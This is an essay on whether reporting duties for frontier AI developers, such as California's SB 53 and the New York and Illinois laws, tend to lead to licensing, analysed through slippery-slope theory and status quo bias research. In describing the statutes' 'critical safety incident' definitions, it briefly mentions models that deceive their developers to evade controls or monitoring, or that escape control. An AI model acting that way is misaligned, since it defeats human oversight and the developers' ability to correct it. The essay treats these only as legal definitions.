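# How reporting duties for AI developers could lead to licensing: the slippery slope argument taken apart

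## The objection, and the difference between reporting and licensing

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, which the statutes call frontier developers, must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties. The core of all four laws is a reporting duty, which requires developers to publish information or send it to the government but not to get permission before proceeding. A licensing law, by contrast, forbids the activity until an authority approves the developer or the model, and lets that authority refuse or revoke approval.

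Some opponents accept that the reporting duties are light but object to what they expect to follow. They argue that reporting makes licensing more likely, because a state that has the reports will eventually want a veto. They conclude that the time to resist licensing is while the proposed bill requires only reports.

### Who makes the objection

The best-documented case is California's SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill by Wiener in 2024. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), a column published on the news site Semafor in the week of the vote on SB 53, said that AI companies opposed the modest bill "as the first step down an onerous slippery slope". Those are the columnist's words. The only company the column quotes is OpenAI, which warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of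 AI innovation". CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which in Albergotti's account looked like a simple requirement but hobbled the state with drawn-out legal battles.

The comparison to CEQA describes a somewhat different danger from licensing. CEQA's problems came from lawsuits over its original requirement, and a reporting law could likewise become burdensome without any legislature voting for a permit system. New York and Illinois have partly guarded against this, since neither state's act creates a private right to sue. Albergotti also quotes an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, who made a different complaint, that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is an objection to the law as it stands, and it would hold even if no further regulation followed.

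It is hard to tell how many companies held the slope view. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer the think tank published after Newsom signed the bill, describes the industry's response as cautiously supportive. It reports that OpenAI and Google had not opposed the law, though both wanted federal rules to override a state patchwork. The explainer differs from Semafor's account, perhaps because of timing or because the two count different things as opposition. Anthropic backed the bill before the vote, arguing that it would formalize what leading developers already did and that without it companies might put growth ahead of safety. Albergotti was told that the White House saw the bill as one more reason for a federal block on state AI laws. OpenAI's own position had changed greatly since 2023, when it openly advocated licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS's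 *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank.

The objection can make sense even for a company that likes the reporting law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 1 unit from a reporting law that makes its rivals disclose the same things it does, and would lose 100 units under licensing. It should oppose the reporting law if that law raises the chance of licensing by more than one percentage point. The dispute therefore depends on how much the law raises that chance, and the public statements of 2025 contain no estimate of this.

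### What the reporting laws require

The three state laws share most of their text, and the template is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it puts most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. The number of models is projected to grow faster. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts only a handful above the threshold so far but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also says the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

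A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. For each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

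For incident reports, the statutes list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth can arise before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

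The differences lie mainly in deadlines, filings, audits and fines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
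| Filing | None before operating | Disclosure statement before operating, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement before operating, renewed yearly | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
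| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025 |

As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties had begun. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Older descriptions of the act, including Brookings', give outdated fines of $10 million and $30 million. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its duties begin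 in two stages, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains when each one starts. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, the top fine for a first violation in any of the three states is 0.2% of annual revenue.

CSIS finds that the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law, and that the harms include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to their severity. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, a power that the New York and Illinois acts do not expressly grant to anyone. Even so, a provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model.

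### From publication to permission

A legislature can regulate AI developers in several ways. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools, each with its own difficulties. Splitting disclosure into publication and incident reports, and adding government testing, gives six steps, listed here in rough order of how involved the state is.

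| Step | What the developer must do | What the state may refuse | If officials never reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Post a safety framework, and a report with each model | Nothing; it can fine a missing or false document | Release is lawful |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about a serious event by a deadline | Nothing; it can fine a missing report | Operation continues |
| Registration | Enter its name and details on an official list | An incomplete form | The filing stands |
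| Outside audit | Pay an independent firm to check its compliance | Nothing about the model; perhaps the choice of auditor | Release is lawful |
| Government testing | Give officials access to the model before release | Nothing, unless a law ties release to the result | Release is lawful, though the developer may prefer to wait |
| Approval (licensing) | Apply, supply evidence and wait | The developer, the training run or the release | Release is illegal |

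Publishing a framework binds a developer more than the table suggests. All three state laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and New York and Illinois fine it if it does not. For example, if a company writes that it will not release a model above some danger threshold until certain safeguards are ready, the attorney general can sue it for releasing the model without them. But the company chooses the standard, and can change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

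The registration provisions are the part of the American laws worded most like a license. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's act provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and the fee paid, and New York's section 1428 is nearly identical. The rest of the section makes this registration rather than licensing. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about the safety of any model. The agency has no express power to reject a complete statement or to cancel one. A developer that operates without filing risks a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the unpaid fees. Over a year the penalty comes to about $365,000, less than a tenth of a percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

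Under the loosest phrase in both acts, the statement must contain "all the information required by" the agency or office, so officials could ask for more than the listed items, and a developer that could not answer would have an incomplete filing. A court would probably read the phrase in light of the list that follows it, which concerns identity and ownership, but neither act settles the point. Guha and colleagues conclude more generally that the textbook categories, including licensing and disclosure, are malleable. An opponent who worries about section 18 is right about the statute's form, but the section currently requires little more than contact and ownership details.

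Only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to do so. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework and publication duties, describes material deviations and recommends improvements. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the agency and the attorney general. A bad audit does not block a release. Audits could matter more under a federal proposal that DLA Piper (2026) describes, in which the government would license the independent verifiers that large developers would have to hire. (Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.) Under that proposal, the government could refuse to license an auditor but still could not block a model. If a later law also required a clean audit before release, the auditor's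 signature would in effect be a permit, and the government would control who could sign.

Government testing can produce a similar result without any law. CSIS lists five American developers that have agreed to let a federal center evaluate their models before release. The agreements don't make it illegal to release a model that hasn't passed. But a company may be reluctant to release a model while officials are still evaluating it, and if every company waits for approval, the practice is de facto licensing. A later section covers how close the United States came to this in 2026.

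The legal break comes at the last row of the table, where the developer can no longer proceed if the regulator stays silent. SB 53 requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company can publish the report and the model at the same time. The release is lawful even if no state official ever reads the report. Under a licensing requirement, the same inaction would keep the model off the market.

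This changes who is harmed when an agency is slow or short of staff. An overworked office in a reporting system leaves reports unread, and the public bears the risk that a warning goes unnoticed, whereas in a licensing system it holds up releases, which hurts developers and their customers. It also changes who has to go to court. To collect one of the larger fines in Illinois, the attorney general must bring a civil action and prove a violation, but a license applicant who gets no answer has to sue to get one.

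A waiting period comes close to licensing but is still a form of reporting. American merger law makes large companies notify the government of a deal and then wait, usually 30 days, after which they may close it if the agencies have not acted. A similar rule for AI models would give officials time and perhaps a chance to object, which is much more than any of the state laws now provides, but a developer could still go ahead if officials did nothing. The recall power in the EU act also falls on the reporting side, because the Commission has to act, and justify acting, before a provider must stop.

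### Advocates who describe the path openly

Some supporters of AI regulation have written down where they would like it to go. The paper that critics could most easily cite is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* names three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that give regulators "visibility", and mechanisms to ensure compliance. Licensing is one option for ensuring compliance, alongside a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish violations. The paper therefore proposes reporting and considers licensing as parts of one design. It does not predict that reporting will lead to licensing, and it warns against overregulation in the same passage.

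*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) does describe such a sequence. Companies would first notify the government of planned large training runs. Notification "could eventually evolve" into a duty to submit a risk assessment, such as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and in time into preapproval of particular runs, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If regulators could not be assured that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead. A company that could once proceed if the regulator said nothing would then have to wait for approval. Belfield sketches a parallel path for releases, from sharing test results with the government to official authorization.

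Belfield expects in general that existing structures "will generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Opponents fear something close to this, though Belfield welcomes it. But the paper links the move from notification to risk assessment with AI systems becoming more capable and more dangerous. If that happened, governments might well turn to preapproval whether or not they had started with notification.

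Supporters of SB 53 have been vaguer about what should follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law "a critical first step that will inform the policies that follow". The next tasks it lists are better evaluation of models, fuller incident reporting and a response to AI that automates AI research. None of these is a license. But the paper also expects many governments to want assurance about safety testing "before they allow models to be deployed", and a government that allows deployment can presumably also forbid it.

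The statutes show that legislators expected to return to the subject. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York's office, from 2028, and the Illinois agency, from 2029, must report each year and include any updates to the law that they recommend. But the Californian finding concerns which companies the law should cover, and the office and the agency could recommend a repeal as easily as a permit.

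Someone who thinks licensing is the right policy has no reason to oppose reporting because it might lead there. In the invented example above, a company that would lose 100 units from licensing should count a one-percentage-point rise in its likelihood as an expected loss of 1. A person who expects licensing to prevent disasters counts the same rise as a benefit, and so has a reason to support reporting even if the reports turn out to be dull. The two sides can agree on how much reporting raises the chance of licensing and still disagree about whether to require it.

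Other supporters want reporting for its own sake. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that it put existing practice into law, and the reports serve that purpose whether or not another bill follows. Guha and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, in which developers tell the government about harms and near misses, because officials know too little about the emerging risks. They also caution against rushing into heavy regulation, doubt that there are agreed standards for a licensing office to apply, warn that licenses could entrench the largest companies, and urge policymakers to avoid creating a new AI super-agency.

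## What a slippery slope argument must show

The objection to reporting duties is a slippery slope argument. In *Paternalist Slopes* (2007), Whitman and Rizzo conclude from the legal literature that some slippery slope arguments are valid and others are not, and that the way to tell them apart is to identify the process that connects the two steps. They cite the legal scholar Eric Lode's 1999 remark that many introductory logic textbooks classify such arguments as a fallacy, but they disagree with the textbooks. If the textbooks are right, the objection fails whatever the evidence, and nobody needs to study how reporting laws develop.

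### A prediction about what others will do

A slippery slope argument must show that the first step makes the second more likely, not that it logically requires it. The usual complaint is that there is no such logical requirement, which is true of reporting and licensing, since a state could collect reports for fifty years without making anyone wait for approval. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like ends up "materially increasing the probability" that others will make a decision you oppose. Frederick Schauer, in *Slippery Slopes* (1985), which Volokh builds on, likewise asks whether allowing the case at hand makes a later "danger case" more likely. On either definition, the argument is a forecast that can be supported by good or bad evidence.

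Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find three parts in every slippery slope argument: an initial decision that seems acceptable, a later one that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely. The critics of SB 53 had the first two parts, but the third is harder to supply. Semafor's phrase "an onerous slippery slope" describes no process, while Belfield's remark that existing structures create pressure to close loopholes at least points to one.

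A slippery slope argument that doesn't identify a process leading to the outcome shows only that the outcome is possible. *Slippery Slopes That Don't Exist* (The Dish, 2011) quotes the law professor Andrew Koppelman's example of the federal taxing power. In theory, this power allows Congress to tax incomes at 100% and wreck the economy, but there is no slope toward that outcome because nobody in government has an incentive to bring it about.

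Koppelman's example suggests that a slippery slope argument is mere rhetoric unless it identifies something the first step would change for the people who will decide on the second, such as their costs, information, allies or opinions. If an opponent of reporting can't name such a change, the argument is rhetoric, even if licensing is quite likely for other reasons.

### "If we can tell the steps apart now, we can later"

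The most common reply to a slippery slope argument is that a clear line separates the two steps, so we can take the first and refuse the second. For AI laws that line is clear, since only licensing makes a developer wait for approval.

Whitman and Rizzo answer that this reply depends on an ambiguity in the word "we". The legislators who passed the reporting laws of 2025 and 2026 will not all be in office in 2032, and they can't make their successors draw the line in the same place. Volokh cares whether other people are likely to draw it there. A slippery slope also doesn't require most people to change their minds. In a 100-seat chamber where 46 members already favor licensing, a reporting law that leads five more to favor it gives licensing a majority.

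The philosopher Bernard Williams called a distinction reasonable if someone can make a sensible argument for it, and effective if people can defend it "as a matter of social or psychological fact". A voting age of 18 is somewhat arbitrary but very effective. The distinction between reporting and licensing is plainly reasonable, but only political experience can show whether it is effective.

People can also cross a line that they see clearly. Rizzo and Whitman use the name "automaton objection" for the reply that slope arguments treat future decision-makers as automata who cannot resist a bad choice. They answer that an early decision can change the costs and benefits of a later one without taking away anyone's freedom. In their example, a country adopts public health care, and taxpayers start paying for other people's risky habits. This gives the taxpayers a new reason to regulate diet,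 even though they still see the difference between funding health care and banning fatty food.

Schauer thought that a slippery slope claim requires either imprecise language or limited understanding among those who later apply the rule. Volokh disagrees. If Schauer is right, the sharp legal difference between reporting and licensing strongly protects against a slide. But Volokh seems to be right, since the health care example doesn't depend on vague language. The sharp difference makes it unlikely that a legislature would adopt licensing by accident, but it could still do so deliberately, for reasons that the reporting law had created.

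Vagueness matters more within the reporting system. Lode argued that courts are more exposed to it than legislatures, because judges reason from similar cases and dislike arbitrary lines. Whitman and Rizzo agree but add that legislators sometimes write vague laws on purpose, to avoid settling a disagreement, and leave agencies or courts to interpret them. The filing rules in New York and Illinois are loosely worded, so reporting demands could grow one small request at a time, but an agency would have much more trouble interpreting the rules as a power to refuse a release.

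### What makes people believe a slope argument

*The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) tested whether psychology students at Cardiff University found well-supported slope arguments more persuasive than poor ones. A difference would suggest that slope arguments are not simply a trick that works on careless people. In the first experiment, 60 students each read four arguments, on subjects ranging from voluntary euthanasia to stopping mail deliveries to houses with vicious dogs, and rated how convincing they were from 0 to 10. The researchers varied whether the text described a probable or an improbable route to the feared outcome, and whether that outcome was moderately or very bad. In the euthanasia case, the probable version quoted a warning that doctors would struggle to write clear guidelines.

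Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was likelier, and also when it was worse. Both should matter under standard decision theory, which multiplies an outcome's probability by its value, so badness should count for more when the outcome is likely. Corner and colleagues did not detect that pattern in the experiment, but they blamed the small sample and said they had found it in later work. If listeners add the two factors instead of multiplying them, a speaker can make a slippery slope argument more persuasive by portraying licensing as worse, without giving any reason to expect it.

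The second experiment tested whether slippery slopes really occur in how people classify things. Another 60 students read about a fictional dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection for having an "unusually high number of large animal species". Fifteen were told that officials had just protected an area with 194 species, and 11 of them said that an area with 179 also qualified. Another 15 were told that the newly protected area had 218 species, and none of them said that the area with 179 qualified. The remaining students rated the argument that protecting the first area would lead to protection for the one with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the first area had 194 species than when it had 218 (an average rating of 4, against 2.6), which matches how the other students classified the area.

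This is evidence for one kind of slope, in which a borderline case stretches a vague category. The nearest equivalent in the AI laws is the question of which developers count as large. A legislature that has set the line at $500 million in revenue might see lowering it to $400 million as a natural extension. Moving from requiring reports to requiring permission is a different sort of change, and an experiment on counting species provides little evidence about it.

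According to *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025), a 2011 article by Corner and colleagues again found that people respond to how probable the steps are and how much the first and last overlap. Anderson et al. also ran 15 studies of who accepts slippery slope arguments, with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Conservatives rated the arguments as more logical than liberals did, even when the subject was dieting or arriving late for work, which the researchers attribute to a greater reliance on intuition. The association was modest, with standardized coefficients between 0.16 and 0.31 in the first four studies, and political extremism made no consistent difference in those four. The popularity of the claim that reporting leads to licensing is therefore a poor guide to its truth, because people's reactions depend partly on who they are.

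Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) applies the slippery slope argument to itself. Slope arguments rely on people being imperfect at making some distinctions and acting on them. But anyone who uses slope arguments must distinguish good ones from bad ones, and people will be imperfect at that too. If we use the good ones, we will end up using bad ones, so by the same reasoning we should use none.

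The Cardiff results count against Enoch's premise, since the students did tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. However, they had a booklet explaining how the outcome might come about, and people listening to a politician's speech may not get such an explanation. Enoch's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise. Even if using good slope arguments leads people to accept some bad ones, a total ban would make sense only if the bad arguments did more damage than the good ones prevented.

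Enoch's worry does support settling on one version of the argument before judging it, as a precaution. *Living on a Slippery Slope*, by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, observes that people who use these arguments often have several versions and may switch to another when someone objects to the first. An opponent of AI reporting could begin by claiming that agencies seek more power, then respond to an objection by switching to a claim about public opinion, though each claim needs its own evidence.

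### The slope effect

Volokh divides the decision into three questions: how much you like the first step, how much you dislike the second, and how likely the first is to lead others to the second. The answer to the last question is the slope effect:

Slope effect = P(licensing | reporting) − P(licensing | no reporting)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The two probabilities must describe the same country over the same period, once with a reporting law and once without it. A legislator who accepts the trade-off should then vote for reporting if:

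Direct net benefit of reporting > slope effect × net harm of licensing

The direct net benefit is the good the reports do, minus the cost of producing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of licensing is 30% with a reporting law and 22% without one, and that licensing would do 50 units of net harm. The slope effect is then 8 percentage points, which amounts to 4 units of expected harm (8% of 50). Reporting is worth having if its direct net benefit is more than 4 units. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

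| Chance of licensing with reporting | Chance without it | Slope effect | View of licensing | Effect on the case for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | +8 points | Harm of 50 | Cost of 4 |
| 18% | 22% | −4 points | Harm of 50 | Gain of 2 |
| 30% | 22% | +8 points | Benefit of 50 | Gain of 4 |
| 18% | 22% | −4 points | Benefit of 50 | Cost of 2 |

In the second row, reporting lowers the chance of licensing, perhaps because it satisfies public demand for some kind of rule. An opponent of licensing should then support a reporting law even if its direct effects are slightly harmful, up to a loss of 2 units. In the last row, a person who wants licensing and thinks that reporting would reduce the pressure on legislators has a reason to vote against a reporting bill.

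Someone who argues only that licensing is likely has estimated the first probability in the formula and ignored the second. If the chance of licensing is 90% with reporting and 90% without it, the slope effect is zero. Evidence about what advocates want has the same weakness. Supporters of AI licensing will go on supporting it if a reporting bill fails, so their plans raise both probabilities. Volokh suggests that it may be rational to be wary of small proposals from groups that also support larger ones, but the groups' plans matter to the slope effect only if the reporting law makes licensing easier for them to achieve.

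The harm to estimate is the harm licensing would do in the cases where reporting brings it about, which may differ from the harm it would do today. Suppose the reports reveal that a model nearly escaped its developer's control, and legislators respond with licensing. Licensing might then do less harm than 50, or even some good. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related complaint, that people who make slope arguments judge future decisions by present standards. They answer that a first step may produce the bad circumstances that later make the second look reasonable, and that people can sensibly want to avoid those circumstances. This answer supports an objection to a reporting law that creates a groundless panic, but it works less well against a law that uncovers a real danger, because the danger would exist without the reports.

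If a reporting law has a direct benefit of 3 and the risk of it leading to licensing counts as a harm of 4, legislators who fear licensing should reject the law, even though everyone agrees that the reports would be useful. Volokh calls this result, which nobody likes, the "slippery slope inefficiency". If the legislators could credibly rule out the slide to licensing, they could pass the law and gain the benefit of 3.

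### When one event causes both steps

Comparing places that adopted reporting with places that did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the slope effect if some other event, a common cause, makes both reporting and licensing laws more likely.

Suppose 400 out of 1,000 countries experience a shock, such as a serious AI accident or a sudden jump in capabilities. Of the countries with a shock, 80% adopt a reporting law, compared with 30% of the others. Later, 50% of the countries with a shock adopt licensing, compared with 5% of the others. Within each group, the licensing rate is the same whether or not a country has a reporting law, so reporting has no effect on licensing.

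| Group | Countries | Later adopt licensing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, shock | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| Reporting, no shock | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| **All with reporting** | **500** | **169** | **34%** |
| No reporting, shock | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| No reporting, no shock | 420 | 21 | 5% |
| **All without reporting** | **500** | **61** | **12%** |

Licensing follows reporting 34% of the time and follows its absence only 12% of the time, but reporting causes none of this difference. The gap appears because 64% of the countries with reporting had a shock, compared with 16% of those without it. A researcher who saw only the two bold rows would infer a slope effect of 22 percentage points and, with the harm of licensing set at 50, attribute an expected harm of about 11 to reporting, when the true figure is zero. Comparing countries that had a shock only with each other removes the error, but in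 real history it is often hard to say what counts as a shock or how large it was.

The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, made the same point during the American dispute over compulsory health insurance, when critics warned that a duty to buy broccoli would come next. The blog argued that if the two mandates were related at all, it would be through common factors, such as a shared agenda, and passing one would not cause the other. AI laws are especially open to confusion between a common cause and a slippery slope, because an alarming new capability could easily push a legislature toward reporting one year and licensing the next.

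The historical record can also understate the risk of a slippery slope. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a persuasive slope argument may convince people not to take the first step, in which case the slide never happens. The steepest slopes may therefore be missing from the record. Volokh wanted to illustrate his article with real cases but decided against it, because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have happened anyway. A historical sequence from reporting to licensing is therefore weak evidence of a slope unless something else connects the two laws, such as a legislator's stated reasons or the use of the old reports in the new system.

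### The possible mechanisms

Volokh's main contribution is a list of ways one decision can make another more likely. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type of slope | How the first step helps the second | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | It makes the second step cheaper to carry out | An agency already has the staff and files that a licensing office would need |
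| Enforcement-need | People evade it or it fails, and those who dislike the failure want a stronger rule | Developers file empty reports |
| Equality | It treats similar cases differently, and people want the same rule for all | Exempt developers lose their exemption |
| Administration-cost | It is hard to apply, so a simpler and broader rule replaces it | Officials tire of judging each framework and want one fixed test |
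| Attitude-altering | People infer from the law that its justification is sound (the is-ought heuristic) | Voters come to see releasing a model as a matter for the state |
| Erroneous evaluation | People misjudge how well it worked | Reporting gets the credit for a quiet year |
| Small-change tolerance | Each change seems too minor to fight, and the changes add up | A filing gains a fee, then a waiting period |
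| Political power | It changes which groups have influence | Firms that earn money from compliance lobby for more of it |
| Political momentum | A victory makes one side look strong | Legislators join the side that won the last vote |

The first four depend on multi-peaked preferences, meaning that some voters like the middle option less than either extreme. Volokh says slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had no such preferences, because a law that was unpopular before the first step would remain unpopular after it. Some of the nine fit licensing better than others. An equality slope, for example, would more naturally spread reporting to smaller companies than turn it into a permit system.

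Slopes of this kind come close to happening in practice. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog version of part of the article, mentions that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the obscenity test seemed so hard to administer.

Volokh's list does not include mission creep. He was writing about voters, legislatures and courts, and says he did not look closely at administrative agencies. The claim that an office set up to collect reports will seek the power to grant licenses therefore needs support from other sources.

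A mechanism on the list isn't necessarily likely in a particular case. Volokh sets out six paths from gun registration to confiscation but finds only two fairly plausible. For each mechanism, it helps to ask whether there is a causal path from reporting to licensing, whether anyone has observed it, and whether reporting could instead make licensing less likely.

A slippery slope argument must show how something the reporting law does would lead someone with the power to bring about licensing to do so. The claim that "governments always want more" doesn't meet this requirement, because it would be equally true if the reporting bill had been defeated. An argument that starts from "the agency will have a list of every frontier developer" can meet it, although the list might save too little money to change anyone's vote.

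Observation means finding a case, in AI policy or a similar field, where the first step led to the later one by the proposed path, and ruling out a common cause as far as possible. Experiments and case histories are more convincing together than either is alone. An experiment can show that people are capable of sliding, as the Finnish one did, but not that legislatures do. A case history can show a legislature sliding, but it will rarely show what the legislature would have done without the first step.

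Opponents of reporting tend to neglect the remaining question, though its answer can mean that the first step makes the later one less likely. Volokh notes that registering guns might energize gun-rights groups, or might work so badly that former supporters lose faith in gun control generally. AI reporting could similarly give developers a reason to organize, or produce piles of unread documents that discredit the whole approach. Refusing the first step is also risky, since voters may see the refusal as obstinate and turn to the law that opponents feared. If a serious accident happened in a state whose AI companies had just defeated a reporting bill, its legislators might well skip reporting and go straight to licensing.

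## Changed baselines: when the first rule becomes the starting point for the next

Before a reporting law exists, legislators who consider licensing compare it with having no rule. Afterwards they compare it with reporting, so licensing looks like a smaller step. This is roughly what people mean by a first rule "changing the baseline", but the phrase covers three processes. People may prefer whatever arrangement already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias. They may not bother to resist a change that looks small. Or the existing law may alter the choices that legislators vote on, so that licensing wins a vote it would once have lost, even though no legislator's preferences have changed. The difference matters for the argument against reporting, because status quo bias mostly favors keeping the reporting law over moving to licensing.

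### Status quo bias

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked them to choose one of four ways to divide a highway safety budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the question presented all four as new options, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on roads. When it described that split as the current policy, 52% chose it. When it described a different split as the current policy, 16% did. Students also chose each of the other three splits more often when it was described as the current policy, but the increases were smaller, such as from 21% to 32% for an even split.

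Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six such questions and fitted two equations:

Share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share when nothing is the status quo

Share choosing an option when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its share when nothing is the status quo

Suppose 55% of legislators would choose licensing over reporting if they were starting afresh. If a reporting law were in force and the legislators behaved like the students, licensing would get 0.83 × 55%, or about 46%, and lose. Licensing would lose the same fraction of its support if the status quo were no rule at all. So the equations give no reason to expect that a reporting law makes licensing easier to pass, and they suggest that enacting reporting gives it an advantage over licensing that it did not have before.

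The same bias makes a reporting law harder to repeal. If only 40% of legislators would choose reporting over no rule when starting afresh, the first equation implies that just over 50% would keep a reporting law that already exists. An unpopular reporting law could therefore survive long enough for someone to build on it.

These percentages are only illustrative, since students filling in a questionnaire have little at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was weaker when people had stronger preferences, and a legislator who has fought over AI bills probably has stronger views than a student has about an imaginary road budget. But the basic finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found the bias in three. It was strongest in the highway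 question and nearly vanished when people chose the color of a car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the color costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas people may suspect hidden costs in the other changes. Licensing AI models would be expensive and its results uncertain, so if they are right, the bias against moving to it should be fairly strong.

Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions gives more support to the idea of a moving baseline. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. The researchers told them how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought, and varied this figure.

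| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation the students chose |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the starting figure by 200,000 raised the average answer by 47,000, about a quarter as much. Something similar could happen to the parts of an AI law that are matters of degree, such as fines and reporting deadlines. A legislature that inherits a $1 million fine may settle on a higher figure than one that inherits no fine.

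But a starting point can also hold people back. The students who started from 100,000 chose less water for the town than the others, although they had the same information about what the town needed. If a legislature would otherwise have adopted strict rules, an existing mild law might lead it to adopt milder ones.

### Tolerance of small changes

Volokh's small-change slope depends on people not paying attention. In his example, a legislator proposes to ban .50-caliber rifles, which are rare. Most voters don't much care, so they follow the recommendations of politicians and newspapers they trust. Reporters prefer new stories to the sixth or seventh step in a long series. Opponents may keep quiet to avoid seeming extreme. A long run of such changes could end in a law that voters would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once.

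This works only if the supporters of each change are more determined than its opponents. If the opponents are more determined, they can block the small changes too. Volokh therefore calls this slope "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one" in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*.

AI reporting laws don't fit these conditions well. The public may ignore a change in a filing deadline, but SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, and each can afford to have lawyers read every amendment. They also seem willing to object. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted in September that SB 53's backers had amended the bill to address opponents' concerns, although it had already passed the committee by 10 votes to 0. When a federal draft proposed compulsory audits the next year, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*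 reported industry pushback.

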